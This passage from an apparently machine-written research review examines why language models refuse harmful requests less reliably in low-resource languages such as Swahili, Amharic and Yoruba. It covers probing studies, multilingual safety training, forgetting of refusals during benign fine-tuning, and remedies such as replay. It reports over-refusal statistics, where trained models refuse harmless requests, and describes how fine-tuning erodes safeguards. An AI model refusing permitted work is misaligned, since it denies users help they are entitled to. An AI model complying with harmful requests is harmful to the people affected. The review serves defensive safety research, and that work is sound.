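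Aziz and colleagues, like Balani and Panda, used the final token, which is probably the point just before the reply. A middling score there could mean that the model detected the harm but failed to act on it. It could equally mean that something else, such as an alarming word, gave the model a weak tendency to refuse. Similarly, part of the drop in Amharic may reflect a failure to refuse rather than a failure to detect harm.

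### A weak connection to English

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* seems at first to contradict Aziz and colleagues. It covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each language, it takes the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations and measures how much of the English difference it retains:

retained share = (English difference · other difference) / (English difference · English difference) × 100%.

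In the two-number example above, if the English difference were (3, 4) and the Swahili difference were (1, 0.5), the retained share would be (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / (3 × 3 + 4 × 4) = 5/25, or 20%.

For literal translations, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 model-language pairs in the main results. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Rewriting the requests to fit the local culture made little difference.

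The studies differ in several ways that affect the comparison:

| Study | Models | Low-resource languages | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Several families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma | Yoruba | Effect of adding or removing one direction | Works across languages, but only partly in Yoruba |
| Aziz and colleagues | Llama, Qwen, Gemma | Six, including Amharic and Swahili | AUC along a direction from ten languages | Mostly above 0.85, with lower scores |
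| Balani and Panda | Qwen, Aya | Telugu, Swahili, Amharic | AUC of a classifier trained on English | Near 1 with everyday harmless requests, 0.56 to 0.79 with similar ones (Qwen) |
| *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* | Llama, Qwen, Mistral | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili | Share of the English difference retained | Below 10%, except Swahili in Llama |

A language can retain only a small share of the English gap between harmful and harmless scores and still have a high AUC, because the AUC depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of the scores. Suppose the gap is 10 points in English and 1 point in Hausa, so Hausa retains 10%. If the Hausa scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the AUC is 0.99. With a standard deviation of 2, it is 0.64. The low percentages therefore show that the signal is weak, which fits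 the lower scores that Aziz and colleagues found, but they don't show that the two kinds of request are mixed up.

The two papers do conflict where the share is negative. It was −7.4% for Amharic in Llama and −1.1% for Swahili in Qwen, which means that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. The AUC would therefore be below 0.5 unless the scores were very unevenly distributed, but Aziz and colleagues found AUCs far above 0.5 for both languages in their versions of both models.

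One possible reason is that one study derived the direction from English alone and the other from ten languages. This probably isn't a full explanation, because Balani and Panda's classifiers, also trained only on English, still separated Swahili and Amharic requests almost perfectly in the easier test. The choice of requests and layers may matter more. The measure also matters, even within one study. In Mistral, Swahili had a negative retained share, but a classifier trained on English still gave harmful Swahili requests relatively high probabilities of being unsafe.

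Both papers nevertheless favour the second explanation, that models register harm in low-resource languages but don't connect it to a refusal. The August 2026 study supports this less directly. It found that, within each language, literal and culturally adapted versions of the harmful requests differed from harmless ones in nearly the same way. But both versions came from the same requests and were compared with the same harmless ones, so they would probably look alike even if the model had registered no harm in either. The study also cites a fluent Swahili reply in which Mistral complied with a harmful request, which is good evidence that Mistral understood the request but doesn't show whether it registered the harm.

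## Can safety training close the gap without a larger model?

Safety training can close most of the gap in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters if they can already write the language reasonably well. Some of this training also makes models worse at mathematics or more likely to refuse harmless requests. The choice of training data and method probably causes most of that damage, though the published experiments do not rule out a lack of capacity as a cause.

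Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in English and 40% in Yoruba, and its developer adds Yoruba safety data. If refusals in Yoruba rise to 90% and nothing else gets worse, the model had enough capacity, and poor coverage of Yoruba in the safety data explains the gap. If nothing improves, the model may be too small, or pretraining may have taught it too little Yoruba to learn from the new data. A rise in refusals together with a loss elsewhere is the hardest result to interpret, because the model may have lacked the capacity for both abilities, or the new training data may have been poor.

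The corrections by Aziz and colleagues recovered some refusals without changing any parameters, which hints that models have some unused capacity. Training experiments test this more directly.

### An early failure

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen and colleagues gave a model the same safety data in high- and low-resource languages. They started with Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta that had not yet had any safety training. They translated an English dataset of human preferences into four other high-resource languages (Chinese, French, Portuguese and Spanish) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu).

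The table shows the results in percent. The unsafe-answer rates leave out irrelevant replies, so they are shares of the on-topic replies only.

| Model | Unsafe, high-resource | Unsafe, low-resource | On topic, high-resource | On topic, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised training on good responses | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
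| Meta's own chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

In experiments by Shen and colleagues, supervised training lowered the unsafe-answer rate by 20.0 points in high-resource languages but only 9.8 in low-resource ones. (The paper lists 23.0 points for the high-resource languages, apparently because it subtracts from the low-resource starting figure.) Reinforcement learning barely helped the low-resource languages. Training on a single high-resource language helped only high-resource languages, and training on a single low-resource language helped neither group.

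Shen and colleagues infer that the model saw too little low-resource text in pretraining to learn from the safety data. High- and low-resource languages had similar unsafe-answer rates before safety training, and the gap opened afterwards even though the safety data was balanced. The model that scored responses during reinforcement learning had the same problem. It picked the better of two responses 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time, no better than chance, in low-resource ones.

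Their direct test of this explanation is less convincing. They repeated the supervised training on ALMA, a version of Llama-2-7B with extra pretraining on multilingual translation data. ALMA's unsafe-answer rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama's in both the low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between the groups stayed at 13.2 points.

The low share of on-topic replies is another weakness. Multiplying the averages suggests that about 20% of all low-resource requests received an unsafe answer before supervised training, and about the same share did afterwards. Most of the rest received irrelevant text. The training data also came from a machine translation model, and poor translations into Kamba or Igbo could have caused the same failure. Since every model had 7 billion parameters, the experiment cannot separate the effect of limited capacity from that of limited pretraining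 text.

### Less toxic text from English training alone

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, reported a result that seems to contradict this. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train six models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 24,576 pairs of English texts, one toxic and one not. DPO makes the non-toxic text in each pair more probable relative to the toxic one.

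The researchers then gave each model the beginnings of toxic texts in 17 languages and had it write 25 short continuations of each. The chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% in mGPT, the smallest model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama-3-8B. The drop was probably smaller in the larger models because the researchers trained less than 2% of those models' parameters to save computation.

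English training worked in other languages because the model produced toxic text in all of them in much the same way. Each neuron in certain layers responds to a pattern in the text and, when active, makes a group of tokens more probable. Li and colleagues identified 36 neurons in mGPT, out of 196,608, that promoted sexual or insulting words in several languages at once. English training made these neurons less active in all 17 languages. Turning them down by hand instead cut average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

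Li and colleagues think that transfer between languages depends on the task, which would explain much of the conflict between results. A model may be able to avoid toxic text just by suppressing a few neurons shared across languages, whereas refusing a request requires it to recognise the harm and then write a different kind of reply.

The study included no low-resource languages because the tool that scored toxicity doesn't support any. Even among the 17 languages it did include, the four that improved least, Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, were those with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Across languages, improvement correlated with how similarly the model represented a sentence and its English translation (r = 0.73). This is consistent with Shen and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining limits what safety training can achieve.

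The result still counts against the dilution hypothesis. A behaviour that depends on shared neurons needs little extra capacity for each new language, and 1.3 billion parameters were enough here for 17 languages. The continuations did become less fluent by an automatic measure, but BLOOM, another of the models, kept its scores on general tests in the four languages checked.

### Safety data in 44 languages

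Neuwinger and colleagues trained newer models than Shen and colleagues did, and used much more safety data. Language models often refuse to translate harmful requests, so the team took 2,000 such requests in English and replaced the harmful phrases with blanks labelled, for example, "illicit substance". A language model translated these templates, then filled in the blanks in each language with harmful phrases, to create requests that the model being trained should refuse, and with harmless phrases, to create similar requests that it should answer.

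The resulting dataset, MSafeTemp, covers 44 languages. Refusals made up about 10% of the training mix, answers to harmless requests 16%, and general instruction data the remaining 74%. The model went through supervised training on this mix, then DPO on pairs of its own replies. Most of these pairs trained it to answer harmless requests.

The table compares finished chat models before and after both steps, in percent. The first two columns cover HarmBench-based requests in 60 languages, none of which the researchers used for training. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam.

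| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 | 61.6 → 61.7 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 | 70.2 → 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 | 72.0 → 63.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 | 67.1 → 62.3 |

All four models became safer without any added parameters. The test requests came from the same template method as the training data, so familiar phrasing may have helped. However, Llama also improved on MultiJail, a benchmark from another group, where its rate of unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. With two other judge models, Llama's improvement on HarmBench was 10.7 and 17.0 points instead of 13.7.

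The training also worked in languages that it did not include. Llama's unsafe answers fell from 16.0% to 2.0% in the 43 non-English languages with training data, and from 16.0% to 2.1% in the 16 without. In Apertus-8B, the rates after training were 1.1% and 2.3%. (How many languages the safety data needs to cover is a separate question, which *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) tests by varying the training languages.)

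This average flatters the method somewhat. Several of the 16 languages are close relatives of languages in the training data, such as Bosnian (Croatian) and Galician (Portuguese). The five African languages are a harder test:

| Language | In training data | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | yes | 31.8 → 1.3 | 15.3 → 3.6 | 5.8 → 23.1 |
| Swahili | yes | 13.9 → 1.4 | 16.8 → 2.6 | 20.3 → 1.0 |
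| Yoruba | yes | 26.7 → 1.2 | 20.4 → 2.4 | 15.7 → 2.6 |
| Hausa | no | 11.1 → 6.9 | 8.7 → 3.6 | 19.4 → 6.0 |
| Zulu | no | 12.4 → 9.7 | 26.9 → 6.4 | 16.7 → 3.2 |

Apertus improved greatly in the three languages with training data and only slightly in the two without. Data coverage explains this pattern more easily than model capacity, because all five languages share the same 8 billion parameters and Amharic and Yoruba started out worst.

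Olmo became less safe in Amharic, even though the training data included Amharic. As with the larger Olmo model, its rate of unsafe responses may have started low because its Amharic was weak, which the training then improved.

Part of the improvement comes from the models refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones. After training, Olmo refused 45.1% of harmless requests in Swahili, up from 0.3%, while its refusal rate in English stayed at about 10%. Apertus-8B refused 27.3% in Yoruba, up from none. These figures are rough because the researchers could score fewer than 30 replies in some languages.

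### A model as its own teacher

Neuwinger and colleagues had to produce refusals in every training language. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* by using a model's English refusals to train the same model in other languages. Their method needs translated requests but no example replies.

The method uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. For a harmful request in Bengali, the student receives only the Bengali text. The teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English and give its final answer in Bengali, so it is more likely to refuse. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, while the teacher stays fixed. Afterwards the developer keeps only the student, which should refuse the Bengali request without any English input.

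In one version of the method the student writes the practice replies, and in the other the teacher does. The training loss is an average over the tokens of a reply:

loss = average of w × D(student, teacher),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The weight w concentrates the training on the tokens that matter most for a refusal. It is the teacher's certainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by one minus the probability that the student gives to the teacher's preferred token.

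For example, suppose that the teacher's certainty is 0.9 at the word "cannot", to which the student gives a probability of only 0.1. The weight is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the student already gave the word a probability of 0.95, the weight would be 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the token would have little influence. (The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the reply.)

Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested on ten languages. The table shows MultiJail results for Llama-3-8B when the student wrote the practice replies. The rates count both unsafe and unusable replies as failures.

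| Language | In training data | Before | Ordinary supervised training | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | yes | 14.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Korean | no | 17.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Javanese | no | 39.4 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Swahili | no | 69.5 | 50.8 | 4.1 |

Supervised training did slightly better in Bengali, where it had examples to copy, but it left the failure rate in Swahili above 50%. Self-distillation nearly eliminated failures there without any Swahili training data. (The starting rates depend heavily on the model version and the scoring. Neuwinger and colleagues measured only 4.3% unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese for Llama-3.1-8B on the same benchmark.)

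The method also worked on Llama-2-7B-chat, the safety-trained version of the model that Shen and colleagues had started from. After self-distillation, the model's average failure rate across the ten languages was 2.5%. Even if every failure had occurred in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, the average in those three would be only about 8%. Llama 2's pretraining therefore did not rule out low failure rates, at least in these languages. The model could still be too weak in Hausa, Igbo and Kamba for the method to work.

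The method reached its limit with Qwen3-8B. The version in which the teacher writes the replies cut the model's Swahili failure rate from 94.9% to 63.8%. Most of the remaining failures were unusable text, and only 6.7% of the replies were unsafe. Qin and colleagues report that the model reasoned safely in English and then failed to write a proper answer in Swahili. More safety training is unlikely to fix that, because the model first has to learn better Swahili. It is unclear whether this would also require a larger model.

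The method requires a model that already refuses reliably in at least one language, and poor translations of the requests can weaken the result. The main tests measured only responses to harmful requests and performance on exams and mathematics, so they would not show whether the model had started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. Training on harmful requests could well have that effect.

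### Lack of capacity or a poor training mix?

Llama-3.1-8B lost 15.5 points on GSM8K in the MSafeTemp runs. If the model had no spare capacity, learning refusals in 44 languages may have displaced some of its mathematical ability. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest instead that the general instruction data was not good enough and that the supervised training changed the parameters too aggressively.

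Their own additional runs mostly support the first of these suggestions. They trained several base models, which had been through pretraining but not instruction tuning, on the safety data without the general data. The table gives GSM8K scores after supervised training:

| Base model | Before | Safety data only | Full mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 49.9 | 44.7 | 45.2 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 67.6 | 66.8 | 58.0 |
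| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 | 56.3 | – |
| Olmo-3-7B | 75.4 | 80.8 | – |
| Qwen3.5 | 85.1 | 89.5 | – |

Four of the five models learned from the safety data with little or no loss in mathematics. Apertus-v1.5 lost almost 10 points with the full mix but less than 1 with the safety data alone, so the general data caused most of that loss. Its unsafe-answer rate was about the same in both cases (3.6% and 4.1%).

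The other results are less clear. Apertus-8B lost about 5 points whether it was trained on the safety data alone or on the full mix. The safety data alone also lowered its MMLU score from 60.1 to 52.6, while the full mix lowered it only to 59.1. Llama's GSM8K score dropped to 49.2 when DPO followed the safety-only training.

Base models are also an imperfect comparison. Llama's chat version scores 84.0 on GSM8K and its base version 56.0, so Meta's later training had added much that further training could undo. Forgetting may explain much of the loss in the chat version, just as refusals can weaken when a developer trains a finished model on a new language without safety data. A model can forget whenever new training changes parameters that an earlier skill depends on, even if it has spare capacity.

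Comparisons between training methods are stronger evidence that a lack of capacity doesn't explain the gap. Qin and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on a multilingual version of MMLU and on mathematics problems in several languages. Self-distillation left the MMLU score at 48.2% and raised the mathematics score from 56.0% to 58.1%. Ordinary supervised training lowered the two scores to 17.7% and 20.8% respectively. The model had the same number of parameters under both methods, so it had enough capacity for both the refusals and the mathematics.

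The model's exam score of 17.7% was well below the 25% expected from guessing, which also suggests that it had not simply lost its knowledge. It was probably often failing to give valid answers, and may have learned to refuse or to reply in the wrong form. The score fell similarly, to 18.6%, when the researchers showed the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English request. They suspect that the model had learned a shortcut.

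Shen and colleagues had found a smaller effect of the training method in 2024. Updating all of Llama 2's parameters produced nearly the same unsafe-answer rates as training a small set of added parameters. But the fully updated model scored 4.34 on a general conversation test, compared with 5.00 for the model with added parameters and 4.78 for the model without safety training.

The added over-refusal also looks more like a training problem than a limit of model size. Without adding parameters, DPO reduced Llama's over-refusal from 14.1% after supervised training to 5.3%, and Apertus-8B's from 13.4% to 6.3%. When Neuwinger and colleagues rechecked a sample of replies from these two models, most of the over-refusals that supervised training had added were partial or hedged answers. They had also noticed that nearly all the short commands in their safety data called for a refusal, and had added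 short harmless ones so that models would not learn to refuse commands because they were short.

Olmo's over-refusal remained at 19.8% even after DPO, and the cause is unclear. More selective training might help. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that a method targeting the parts of a model that carry safety behaviour across languages kept refusal rates on harmless requests close to those of the original model.

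To distinguish between the explanations, a researcher could train separate copies of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on the full mix, the general data alone and the safety data alone. If the mathematics score falls just as much without the safety data, learning to refuse did not displace mathematical ability. Another run could add better mathematics examples to the full mix. If the score recovers without a larger model and the refusals remain, the original mix caused the drop.

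Repeating the experiment on a 70-billion-parameter model would also test whether limited capacity caused the loss of mathematical ability. If it did, the larger model should lose less. A smaller loss would not be conclusive, because larger models may forget less for other reasons, but an equally large loss would be hard to explain by limited capacity.

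## Does teaching a trained model a new language weaken its existing refusals?

Training a finished model on a new language often weakens its refusals, though not in every model, and further training in English can weaken them as much. Developers can usually prevent most of the loss by mixing a few hundred safety examples into the new training data, which suggests that the model has enough capacity for both the new language and its refusals. Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specific dataset, so it is weaker evidence about training on billions of tokens of a new language.

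### Training together or in sequence

The dilution hypothesis concerns joint training, in which a model is trained on, for example, Yoruba text and English refusals at the same time. If a change to the parameters improves Yoruba but weakens refusals, the next refusal example pushes the parameters back. Training therefore moves toward parameters that suit both. If refusals stay weak however long training continues, the model may be too small.

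Training a chat model on Yoruba alone can make it lose refusals that were previously reliable, which is a case of forgetting. The training loss covers only Yoruba, so nothing corrects a change that weakens refusals. This can happen to a model of any size, even if other parameter values would have given it both good Yoruba and reliable refusals. The model can still keep its information about harmfulness, as *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) notes.

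### Fine-tuning in nine languages

According to Lemofouet and colleagues, research from 2025 found that teaching a safety-trained model a new language can weaken its safety training even when the new data is harmless. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of harmless data on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They generated 1,000 harmless requests and replies in English, translated them into eight languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Tagalog and Irish, and fine-tuned separate copies of each model on each language.

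They gave the models 440 harmful requests in English and in the fine-tuning language, both before and after fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of requests that each of three models complied with.

| Model | Fine-tuning language | Requests in English | Requests in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
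| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

Gemma-3-1B complied with more than twice as many English requests after training in English, Portuguese or Hindi, so most of the damage came from fine-tuning itself. With gentler training settings, Portuguese data did less damage (36.8%) than English data (44.1%). The language mattered more in Llama-3.2-1B, where English data raised compliance by 4 points, Portuguese data by 15 and Hindi data by 16.

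Qwen3-0.6B looks safer after fine-tuning, but it also complied with fewer harmless requests, so it had probably just become a worse model.

Results for requests in the fine-tuning language are harder to interpret. Gemma's compliance rate in Portuguese more than tripled, but it started well below the English rate, so part of the increase may come from the model's improved Portuguese rather than weaker refusals, as with Olmo in Amharic.

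The models with 3 to 4 billion parameters generally changed less, but Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training on Portuguese. Training it in languages other than English, however, mostly made it less compliant in English. In a smaller test, training Llama-3.1-8B on English data raised its compliance with harmful English requests more than training it on Hindi data did.

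Hawkins and colleagues found no significant link between the resource level of the fine-tuning language and compliance in English in any of the six models. When they tested in the fine-tuning language, compliance in both models with 1 billion parameters rose more for high-resource languages. These results are some evidence against the idea that new languages weaken refusals by taking up capacity, because the languages a model knows least leave the most to learn and so should probably do the most damage. But nine languages are few for such a test, and 17% of the checked Irish translations were inaccurate.

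Hawkins and colleagues also say the models already supported all nine languages, so the training was closer to practice than to learning a language from scratch. A developer building a model for a national language may instead continue pretraining on billions of tokens. That changes the parameters far more and could weaken refusals more, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

### Several tasks in a row

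Experiments with ordinary tasks also suggest that training on a new language is not especially harmful. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3-8B in turn on writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples for each task. German summaries alone raised the rate of unsafe answers to English requests from 5.8% to 28.7%, but code alone raised it to 30.4%. Science questions raised it to only 10.4% when they came first.

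After the model learned all three tasks, its unsafe-answer rate averaged 33.5% across the six possible task orders, ranging from 19.6% to 52.1%. The rate was highest when science questions came last, so the effect of a task depends on what the model learned before it. The researchers did not test refusals in German.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, found even larger differences between tasks. They gave Llama-2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned separate copies of it on harmless data. The unsafe-answer rate was 66.0% after 5,000 mathematics problems, 46.4% after 10,000 coding examples and 6.2% after 5,000 film-review sentences that the model had to label positive or negative.

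Losses can also build up over successive adaptations. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat to medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. Its safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9. The score averages a refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a score for lack of bias, so losing every refusal would lower it by at most 33 points. The fall of 47.8 points over the first three domains must therefore include worse truthfulness or more bias, so it does not measure forgotten refusals alone.

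Models of the same size can differ in how easily they forget, which is hard to explain by capacity. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, which were safety-related text for one and ordinary web text for the other. After identical later training, the first refused 69.1% of harmful requests and the second 59.0%. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems nearly quadrupled the unsafe-answer rate of standard models but barely changed it in models that had learned about safety during pretraining.

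### Replaying old safety examples

The simplest remedy is replay, which turns sequential training partly back into joint training. It works as follows:

1. Before the new training, the developer saves some harmful requests with refusals, and ideally some harmless requests with answers.
2. The developer mixes these examples into the new data.
3. At each step, the training procedure calculates loss = loss on new examples + β × loss on saved examples, where β sets the weight of the saved examples.
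4. It adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum. A change that makes refusals less probable raises the second term, so later steps tend to reverse it.

A variant also saves the scores that the old model gave to every possible next token at each position in a saved reply. The second term penalises the squared difference between the old and new scores. This trains the model to behave as it did before, including any faults, whereas ordinary replay trains it to give the saved replies.

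In tests by Alssum and colleagues, the variant with 250 saved examples cut the unsafe-answer rate after mathematics training from 66.0% to 0.5%. The model solved 14 fewer of the 500 mathematics problems, scoring 22.0% instead of 24.8%. In a harder test, a tenth of the new data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. With only 50 saved examples, the unsafe-answer rate was 3.5%, compared with 76.7% without replay.

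Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the two kinds of replay, using 500 saved examples alongside the 5,000 new ones for each task. The table shows averages over three task orders, in percent. The refusal rates come from OR-Bench, which includes harmless requests designed to sound harmful:

| Model | Training | Unsafe answers | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
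| Llama-3-8B | Before the three tasks | 5.8 | 97 | 72.4 | 25 |
| Llama-3-8B | No replay | 38.3 | 64 | 11.1 | 53 |
| Llama-3-8B | Saved replies | 1.2 | 100 | 77.2 | 23 |
| Llama-3-8B | Old model's scores | 4.9 | 98 | 74.9 | 23 |
| Mistral-7B | Before the three tasks | 52.1 | 72 | 13.0 | 59 |
| Mistral-7B | No replay | 69.6 | 15 | 3.9 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | Saved replies | 1.0 | 99 | 66.4 | 33 |
| Mistral-7B | Old model's scores | 46.7 | 70 | 18.1 | 52 |

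Matching the old scores kept both models close to where they had started. Replaying saved replies made Mistral much safer than before, but it then refused two thirds of the harmless requests, probably partly because 70% of the examples were refusals. When the researchers combined both kinds of replay, reducing that share to 50% lowered over-refusal by 11 to 15 points in the two orders tested, while unsafe answers rose by 1 to 6 points.

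Llama's selectivity more than doubled without replay, because fine-tuning also removed most of its over-refusal on this test. With the harmless requests from XSTest, which Llama rarely refused to begin with, selectivity would instead fall from about 92 to 60. (The harmful refusal rates rest on only 60 requests, so small differences mean little.)

### Protecting certain directions

Another approach is to modify each update, the set of small changes that a training step makes to the parameters. An update has a direction, and the developer can remove the part that would weaken refusals.

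Imagine a model with two parameters. The Yoruba examples call for the update u = (3, −5), while the saved refusals call for s = (1, 1). To see whether they conflict, the training procedure multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results: 3 × 1 + (−5) × 1 = −2. A negative result means that the Yoruba update would make refusals worse. The procedure then removes the conflicting part:

new update = u − (u · s)/(s · s) × s = (3, −5) + (1, 1) = (4, −4).

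The new update still helps with Yoruba but no longer moves the parameters against s. If the result had been positive or zero, the procedure would have left u unchanged. The procedure protects refusals only approximately, because s itself changes as training moves the parameters. In the mathematics test by Alssum and colleagues, it kept the unsafe-answer rate at 0.9%, while a method that discouraged changes to individual parameters important for safety left the rate at 44.8%.

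SafeAnchor, Guo and colleagues' method, protects several directions at once. It uses 500 safety examples to find the directions where changes most affect the model's safe replies. About eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of the variation. SafeAnchor removes most or all of an update's movement along these directions, whether it would help or harm, and recalculates them after training on each domain. It also penalises changes in the model's output on the safety examples, and trains on those examples again if refusals fall too far.

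After training on medicine, law and code, the model's safety score was 85.2 with SafeAnchor and 43.6 with ordinary fine-tuning. Its average score on the new tasks was 61.4 with SafeAnchor and 62.7 with ordinary fine-tuning. Strictly blocking the protected directions, without the other parts of the method, lowered the task score to 58.3. The new tasks therefore seem to depend on some of the same directions as safety, although a less strict rule recovered most of the loss.

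A developer can also avoid harmful updates without any safety data. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) dropped training examples with unusually high or low loss, then calculated how large an update each remaining example would produce. They trained only on the fifth of examples whose update size was closest to the median. The examples with large updates often had very short answers, unlike the longer replies the chat model had learned to give.

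Over four successive tasks, this selection cut the average unsafe-answer rate from 36.7% to 10.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.2% to 18.3% in Llama-3.1-8B. Training on a random fifth of the examples gave rates of 31.1% and 31.9%, so using less data explains only part of the improvement. Average task scores were 1.8 points higher in Qwen and almost unchanged in Llama. It is unclear whether the same filter would work for Yoruba text, since most earlier methods for finding examples that weaken safety ignore language, according to *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026).

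### Was there room for both?

If replay preserves refusals and the model still learns the new task equally well, the model has enough capacity for both. This was true of Llama-3-8B when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used replay that matched the model's old scores. Its unsafe-answer and over-refusal rates stayed near their starting values, and it scored 53.9 on coding, slightly above the 52.8 it reached without replay. Forgetting, not a lack of capacity, therefore explains why the model lost refusals without replay.

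If replaying safety data failed to preserve a model's safety, that would be weaker evidence that the model lacked capacity, because another method might still work. Guo and colleagues found that mixing 10% safety data into each domain's training data kept Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score at only 64.8. SafeAnchor reached 85.2 with the same model and slightly better task scores, so the simpler mix had not used all the available capacity.

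The successful tests involve a few narrow tasks, and a model with room for those may not have room for a hundred languages. Guo and colleagues note that training on enough domains in sequence could use up the directions that are free of safety information, though they saw no sign of this after five domains. Tests that successfully replay English refusals also provide no evidence about refusals in Yoruba.

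A more direct test would be to continue pretraining models of several sizes on a lot of Yoruba text, with and without replay, and measure refusals in both languages. If a small model could keep its English refusals only by learning less Yoruba, while a larger model trained the same way could keep them and still learn Yoruba well, limited capacity would be a credible explanation.

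## Can refusals weaken without any sign in the training loss?

Refusals in one language make up so little of the training text that a model could lose most of them without a visible change in its average loss. In experiments on compressed models, refusals similarly fell sharply while general measures of quality stayed level. Separate loss figures for each language and behaviour would give some warning, but developers also need to test refusals directly.

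### What the average conceals

The training loss is an average over all tokens, so each kind of text counts in proportion to its share:

total loss = sum of (share of tokens × loss on those tokens).

Suppose that refusals in Yoruba make up 1 token in 100,000, and that the loss on them rises by 1 nat, the unit of loss when the formula uses natural logarithms. A rise of 1 nat means that the probability of the correct token has fallen by a factor of about 2.7, for example from 0.9 to 0.33. That is a large change in behaviour, but the total hardly moves (the numbers are made up):

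| Text | Share of tokens | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Other text | 39.999% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Refusals in Yoruba | 0.001% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 100% | 2.199985 | 2.199995 |

The total rises by 0.00001, far less than the loss varies between training runs that differ only by chance. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times on 200 million tokens, changing only the random starting parameters and the order of the text. The final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0082, about 800 times the effect of the lost refusals. Larger training runs may vary less, but even a hundredth of that variation would hide a change of 0.00001.

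Refusals have a larger share in safety training. They made up about 10% of the mix that Neuwinger and colleagues used, spread over 44 languages. If each language had an equal share of the tokens, a rise of 1 nat in the loss on one language's refusals would add about 0.002 to the average loss. That is over 200 times as much as in the first example, but still easy to overlook. If later training uses text without refusals, the training loss doesn't include them at all.

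### Small shifts can change the whole reply

Loss changes smoothly, but a model either refuses a request or doesn't. A model that always chooses the most probable first word might give "Sorry" a probability of 0.52 and "Sure" a probability of 0.48. If training swaps the two probabilities, the model complies instead of refusing, but the loss on "Sorry" rises by only 0.08 nats. The loss on the rest of the refusal may not change at all, because it is calculated with the earlier words of the refusal as given. Over a refusal of 50 tokens, the average rise would then be 0.0016 nats per token.

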